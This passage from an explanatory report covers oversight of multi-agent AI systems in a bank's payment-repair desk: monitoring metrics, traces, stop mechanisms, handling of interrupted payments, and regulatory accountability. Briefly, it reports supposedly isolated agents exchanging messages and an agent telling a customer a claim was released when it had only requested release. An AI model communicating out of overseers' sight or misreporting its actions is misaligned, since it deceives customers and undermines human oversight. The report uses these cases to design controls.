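| Reversals (payments the bank has to take back or correct) | 100 a day | Above 130 |
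| Handoffs per case | Four | More than 50 payments a day with over six |
| Disagreement between the lookup agent and a checking agent | 3% of countries | Below 2% or above 4% |
| Queue age (how long the oldest case has waited) | Under 15 minutes | Over 30 minutes |

A falling escalation rate deserves as much attention as a rising one, because the agents may have stopped recognising difficult cases. Chance variation in payments would typically move the daily rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a change of two points almost certainly has another cause. That cause may be harmless, such as a large customer starting to fill in its country codes.

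Less disagreement can also be a bad sign, for instance if the checking agent has started to see the lookup agent's answer first.

Reversals are the most direct evidence of errors, but they arrive late. A supplier may take weeks to report that its money is missing. The bank should count each reversal under the day it sent the payment, or a fault from last month will look like a new one.

Averages can hide problems in the other two measures. If 1% of payments went round in loops and needed eight handoffs, the average would rise only from 4 to 4.04. The average wait covers only completed cases, so it leaves out any case that nobody has opened. The age of the oldest waiting case reveals such a delay.

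Every alert needs a person responsible for responding to it. At Knight Capital, 97 emails went unread. IMDA recommends holding minor alerts for a scheduled review and letting serious ones halt the agent until someone has looked at the case. The bank also has to limit false alarms. If each of the five measures raised one on 1% of days, the desk would get about one false alarm every 20 working days, few enough for staff to take alerts seriously.

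The bank should also monitor messages between agents, including agents it believes have no contact with each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages.

### A trace that leads back to a person

When a payment goes wrong, the bank needs to find out who ordered each action and what the agent relied on. A list of messages in order of time doesn't show this reliably, because agents work on many payments at once. Each record in the trace should therefore have a link to the delegation behind the action and a separate link to the evidence used. For the wrong York, the trace could look like this:

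| Record | Who acted | Action | Delegated in | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of payments | Authorised the desk to repair payments up to $1 million | – | Approval by the bank's release board |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Ordered a country lookup | 1 | The stopped payment |
| 3 | Lookup agent | Chose Australia | 2 | The town name |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Ordered the repair | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Repair agent | Changed the country code from blank to AU | 4 | 3 |

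The delegation links lead from record 5 through record 4 to the head of payments, who authorised this kind of repair. The evidence links lead to record 3, where the lookup agent made the mistake. An investigator who followed only the delegation links would miss the lookup agent, because it didn't order the repair.

The bank's software has to write these records, since an agent's own account may leave things out or be wrong. Each record also needs the time, the permission used, the version of the model and instructions, and any value the agent replaced. IMDA recommends storing logs so that nobody can delete records of failures.

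One of IMDA's case studies applies the same principle to a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that includes a limit on the total bank transfer. The system checks every action against the authorisation and records each step, including blocked actions. Records of blocked actions are useful because repeated attempts to exceed a limit may be the first sign that an agent is malfunctioning or that someone is manipulating it.

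If each payment produced 20 records, the desk would store 200,000 a day. Nobody can read them all, so software has to search them for warning signs, and people have to read the traces of sampled and disputed payments.

### Stopping an agent, a function or the whole network

The bank has to enforce a stop through the payment system and the authorisation server, which then refuse the agents' requests. It needs three sizes of stop:

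| What to stop | How | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, such as the lookup agent | Revoke its login and current passes, and send its new cases to staff | The other agents finish payments that already have a reliable country |
| One function, such as sending money to new accounts | Make the payment system refuse this action from every agent | Lookups, screening and other payments |
| The whole network | Close the intake, revoke all agents' passes and refuse their logins | Staff repair payments by hand |

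The smallest stop that contains the problem causes the least delay. If nobody yet knows the cause, the bank can stop the release of money first, because it may be unable to get that money back. The person on duty must be able to do this without waiting for a meeting. Engineers should not change the software until the stop has taken effect, since Knight's losses grew after its staff changed working servers during the crisis.

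Stopping the agents may take longer than expected. If the payment system checks only a pass's signature and expiry time, a pass that is valid for five minutes keeps working until it expires, even if the bank has revoked the agent's login. At the desk's normal pace, the agents could send about 83 more payments in those five minutes without human review. The payment system therefore has to check a list of revoked passes before releasing each payment, and the bank should rehearse the stop and time it.

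It also needs a plan for the work the agents no longer do. Makers of ordinary automations often leave this out. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public designs on n8n, a platform for building automations, and found that fallback routes and failure alerts were relatively uncommon. The designs are templates that users share, so banks may well do better.

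The 21 reviewers on the invented desk have a total of 126 hours a day. At five or six minutes a payment, they could repair about 1,260 to 1,510 of the day's 10,000 payments by hand, not counting the time needed to approve the repairs. That leaves at least 8,490, so the bank has to decide beforehand which payments go first, such as wages and payments with a deadline that day. Staff also need regular practice, because IMDA warns that people may forget how to do a task that agents have taken over.

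### What happens to half-finished payments

A stop can catch payments at any point. The bank can't treat them all alike, because some have changed nothing and others may already have moved money. Suppose the desk has 120 payments in progress when it stops:

| State of the payment | Number | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| No agent has changed the record | 70 | Returns it to the queue, where a clerk starts from the original documents |
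| An agent has changed the record, but nobody has approved it | 30 | Restores the old values and holds the payment |
| Approved but not sent | 12 | Withdraws the approval and has a person check the payment again |
| Sent, but without confirmation | 8 | Finds out whether the payment went through before anyone sends it again |

The eight payments without confirmation are the most dangerous, because if five had gone through and staff resent all eight, the bank would pay five suppliers twice. To prevent this, every payment should keep the same unique reference when someone resends it, and the payment system should reject any reference it has already processed. Any cash or credit reserved for these payments stays reserved in the meantime.

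A clerk may correct a record after the agent has changed it, and automatically restoring the old value would then erase the correction. The software should restore the old value only if nobody has changed the record since the agent did.

Payments that the network completed before the stop may also be wrong. If the lookup agent had been faulty for two hours, it would have handled about 2,500 payments in that time. The evidence links in the trace can help narrow these down, for example to payments where the country came from the town name alone.

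To recover a completed payment, the bank has to ask the receiving bank to return the money. The record should therefore distinguish between requesting the money and getting it back. In one Bank-World attempt, the agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, although the agent had only asked another department to release it.

Before restarting, the bank should repeat the tests that cover the fault and then release a small share of payments, as it did at the launch. Restarting everything at once would overwhelm the reviewers. After a full day's stop, the backlog would produce about 1,700 escalations on top of the usual 2,000. The 21 reviewers can handle at most 2,520 a day, even with no pauses between cases, so they would need about four days to clear the backlog.

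## Assigning responsibility under financial regulation

When a network of agents sends money to the wrong place, regulators hold the bank responsible, and in some countries they can also hold individual managers responsible. As of December 2026, the binding rules they apply mostly don't mention agents. The texts that do are mostly guidance, reviews and proposals.

Three general laws matter most for assigning responsibility. The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a bank. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology risk in financial firms, and the EU AI Act covers AI systems in all industries.

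The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed agents directly in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It also published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a review led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. In the United States, three federal regulators issued joint guidance on models, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, have also addressed agents.

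| Text | Date | Legal status | Mentions agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | In force for banks since March 2016 | Law | No |
| DORA (EU) | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Law | No |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as personal credit scoring (EU) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Law, but these duties don't apply yet | No, but it covers AI systems in general |
| Bank of England's model-risk principles (UK) | In force since 17 May 2024 | Supervisory expectations | No |
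| FCA's page on agentic AI (UK) | 24 November 2026 | Expectations under existing rules | Yes |
| FCA's examples of good and poor practice (UK) | 19 October 2026 | Examples that create no new requirements | Yes |
| Mills Review (UK) | 6 July 2026 | Recommendations to the FCA's board | Yes |
| Model-risk guidance (US) | 17 April 2026 | Guidance without enforceable standards | Only to exclude them |
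| FINRA's annual oversight report (US) | December 2025 | Observations that create no new requirements | Yes |
| MAS's draft guidelines on AI risk (Singapore) | 13 November 2025 | Draft for consultation | Yes |

### Who is accountable when a chain of agents acts?

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a senior manager answers for an area of the business, whoever or whatever does the work there. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the regulator act against that manager if it can show three things:

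1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
3. The manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

None of these conditions requires the regulator to identify the agent that made the mistake. Deciding what counts as a reasonable step is difficult when agents do most of the work.

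The Mills Review describes five levels of autonomy, which Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) explains in terms of the human's role:

- Operator: a person uses AI as a tool.
- Collaborator: the person and the AI system plan and act together.
- Consultant: the system recommends, and the person decides.
- Approver: the system prepares an action, and the person authorises it.
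- Observer: the system acts within agreed limits, and the person monitors the results.

The Mills Review found that the regime works well at the first three levels, according to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026). At the last two, it may be harder to identify the manager who was really in charge or to prove that this manager took reasonable steps. One reason is that people can't easily see how the system reached a decision. Another is drift, a gradual change in how a model performs.

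The invented payment-repair desk uses those two levels, with people approving the 2,000 payments escalated each day and only monitoring the other 8,000. BNY's payments agent is at the approver level because its repairs normally go to a person.

The review covers retail finance, and Kirk and colleagues warn wholesale firms not to assume that its findings apply directly to them. A desk that repairs payments between companies is largely outside the review's focus. The FCA's October 2026 examples have a wider scope and are relevant to any regulated firm that uses AI in its operations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

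The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their business areas from the design stage onwards. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that these managers don't have to be technical experts but must understand enough to oversee and challenge the work.

A chain of agents can span two managers' areas of responsibility. For example, the head of payments may be responsible for the repair agent and the head of compliance for the screening agent. If neither is responsible for the handoff between them, each can blame the other when the screening agent checks the wrong country. The bank should make one senior manager responsible for the whole network and record this in that manager's statement of responsibilities.

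US banks have no equivalent regime. Their regulators start from the bank's conduct and can still criticise weak risk management if it leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026).

### Is the network one model or many?

Banks normally test and approve a model before using it, and they keep a list of all their models. The US guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes software that follows fixed rules without such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

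The guidance does not cover the desk's five agents or the software that writes the country code. But if the bank used a separate statistical program to estimate whether an agent was right, that program could count as a model. A bank that followed only the guidance might therefore validate the program that decides whether a person sees a payment, but not the agents that choose the country.

A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools that the guidance excludes, such as agents, according to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by the software supplier Roval AI. The regulators also planned to ask banks for information about agents but had not done so by July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

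The Bank of England's principles define a model more broadly, to include methods that produce qualitative results. An agent's choice of country could therefore count as a model's output. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

Neither definition settles whether five agents are one model or five. The safest answer is to keep a record at three levels:

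| Level | What the bank approves | When it repeats the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Its use for this kind of work | The supplier releases a new version |
| Each agent | Its task, instructions, tools and permissions | Any of these changes |
| The network | The order of the work, the handoffs, the shared limits and the escalation threshold | The bank adds an agent or changes a route |

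If all five agents use the same language model, a new version of that model affects every agent's approval. The third level covers joint failures, such as the three loans that together exceeded the credit limit.

MAS's draft guidelines support this approach indirectly. They would have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. A network could rate higher on all three than any single agent in it.

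### When must a human be able to intervene?

None of the UK texts in the table requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on such approval was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026, for Reuters).

The FCA expects clear triggers for escalation and expects compliance, risk and audit staff to have the authority to intervene. It also warns firms not to depend too much on people to prevent bad results. If a bank's reviewers correct the same mistake every day, the bank should consider changing the agents rather than adding reviewers.

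Kirk and colleagues think a bank is unlikely to satisfy the Senior Managers Regime just by stating that a person is "in the loop". They advise firms to document what the person has to do, when that person can intervene and how to escalate a problem.

On its page about agents, the FCA says firms have to show that they understand the controls they need both in real time and in stress situations (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). A mechanism for stopping an agent that works on a quiet morning may not meet that expectation if it takes too long in the hour before a payment deadline.

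The AI Act has more specific requirements for high-risk uses, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not detecting financial fraud. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment.

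A network of agents that assesses personal loans in the EU will therefore have to meet these requirements. Payment repair and company credit assessments aren't on the list, but the bank may still want the same ability to override and stop its payment agents.

### What records must the bank keep?

A senior manager needs evidence from before the failure to defend a decision. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before organising oversight of them, which left gaps in accountability. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that other firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve new uses, so their documentation had gaps.

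The traces described earlier record what the agents did. They can't explain why people allowed the agents to do it. The bank should also keep the following:

- the names of the people who approved each agent and the network, and the test results they saw;
- the reason for the escalation threshold, including the assumed cost of an error;
- any objections from the control functions, and how the business responded;
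- each change to the agents, with the date and the person who authorised it.

This list is advice based on the regulators' concerns, not a legal requirement. The FCA's examples create no new duties, so they don't set a format or retention period for traces.

The AI Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Recording each step is also useful in practice because, according to FINRA's report, the result can be hard to trace or explain when an agent carries out a task with many stages.

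Incident records will matter more in the UK. According to Legal 500, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced in October 2026 that the existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss is a failure stopped before it does harm.

The bank will have to decide which near-misses are significant. At the invented desk, reviewers could correct up to 450 wrong payments a day, and reporting each one would serve little purpose. The bank would have a stronger reason to report a single payment to a sanctioned company that a specialist stopped by chance. It should write down its criteria and the reasons for them, then revise them if the FCA gives more detail.

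### What changes when a supplier runs an agent?

If another company runs the lookup agent, the bank still answers to its regulators for the result. Albu reports that the FCA considers the firm and its senior managers responsible whether they build the system or buy it. DORA has the same basic rule for EU firms that buy technology services.

Using a supplier changes how much the bank can see and control. Suppose the supplier changes the language model over a weekend, and the lookup agent's accuracy falls from 99% to 98%. The desk then has 100 more wrong countries a day. If the supplier doesn't tell the bank about the change, the bank may find out only when payments start to be returned.

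The FCA recommends that firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice of such updates. They should also have a fallback if the service fails and a plan for leaving the supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, DORA requires contracts to give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and to receive notice of developments that could materially affect the service. The contract for the lookup agent should also give the bank access to traces, or the bank won't be able to investigate a mistake.

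Kirk and colleagues also say that firms should review the conditions under which an outside system may start an action or trigger a process inside the firm. This matters particularly for agents. For instance, a supplier's lookup agent could return a country, but the bank's own system would decide whether to act on it.

A contract can entitle the bank to compensation, but it can't transfer the bank's duties to the supplier. The supplier may also have its own duties. A supplier whose agent provides payment services in the UK may need authorisation from the FCA, even if it describes itself as a technology company. TheCityUK, an industry body, reported that its members wanted clearer rules for supply chains that include unregulated firms.

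### One wrongly released payment

Suppose the invented bank in the earlier case of the wrong York is British and releases the $640,000 payment. The supplier turns out to be the sanctioned British company. The screening software had discarded the name match because it had the wrong country for the supplier. Nobody reviewed the payment because it was below $1 million and the agents rated it 99% likely to be correct. An outside company runs the lookup agent.

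| Who | What this person or firm answers for | What the bank would investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager of the desk | Monitoring the agents and stopping them | Whether the manager ignored a fall in escalations or another warning |
| Owner of the intake agent | Passing on all the compulsory facts | Why the agent could leave out the postcode |
| Owner of the lookup agent | The quality of its answers, including the supplier's work | Why the agent could present a guess as an answer |
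| Owner of the screening agent | Screening against reliable information | Why a guessed country was enough to discard a match |
| Owners of the repair and submission agents | Correct changes and a meaningful final check | Why the check compared two copies of the same country |
| Business head, as the senior manager | The whole network, its limits and its escalation threshold | Whether anyone had tested the agents together on ambiguous addresses |
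| Control functions | Challenging the design and intervening if necessary | Whether compliance had approved the screening rule and audit had tested it |
| Supplier | What it promised in the contract | Whether it had changed the model without notice |

The human manager has a good defence if no warning appeared, because they had no chance to see this payment. The agents' owners answer to the bank for their parts of the work, but they don't become senior managers in law just because the bank has named them as owners.

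The business head's position is the hardest to defend, because the desk's 98% threshold is based on an average error cost of $250. A payment to a sanctioned company can cost far more, so the average is a poor justification for letting such payments through. That position would be stronger if the bank had considered this risk separately, tested the screening rule and recorded why it accepted the result.

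Neither a single wrong payment nor a low error rate proves whether the senior manager took reasonable steps. Even when the error rate is low, the same flaw could affect every supplier in a town called York.

### Do existing rules suffice?

Some argue that existing accountability rules can cover AI agents because banks already delegate work to thousands of employees and outside firms. PA Consulting points out that the Senior Managers Regime has never required managers to do everything themselves. It requires clear accountability, effective oversight and evidence, all of which a bank can provide for agents too.

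The Mills Review largely agrees. None of its respondents wanted to change the accountability model, and it recommended no new senior management roles. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, had warned against adding rules too early. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI.

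A clear duty doesn't help much if nobody knows how to meet it. A senior manager can't read 200,000 trace records a day or predict every effect of a new model. Without a clearer standard, the regulator might judge the manager's decisions with hindsight, or be unable to prove that the manager missed any particular step. The Mills Review suggests clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argues that the FCA's October examples do little to clarify what it expects.

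Those who think the rules fall short also point to losses that no single agent caused. After the breach of the credit limit, for example, the owners of the three lending agents could each show that their agent had worked as intended. Breeden said the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers described this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient.

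If three agents inside one bank make loans against the same credit line without a shared ledger, management has failed, even if every agent followed its instructions. Somebody either decided to allow this arrangement or failed to decide who was responsible for it. The Knight Capital case also shows that a regulator can act against a firm for inadequate controls without finding an employee who intended the loss. The existing rules can therefore assign responsibility for the three loans, provided that the bank has made someone responsible for the shared limit.

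Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents belong to different banks. Each bank might take reasonable steps, and their agents could still all sell the same asset or withdraw cash at once. No senior manager is responsible for the combined result. The Mills Review concluded that regulators can't keep supervising firms one by one when many of them depend on the same AI systems.

The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance. It will cover the agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, how they carry out actions and who is accountable. The October announcement gave no details of how the framework would work, so a bank can't yet use it to decide who is responsible for a loss that several firms' agents cause together.
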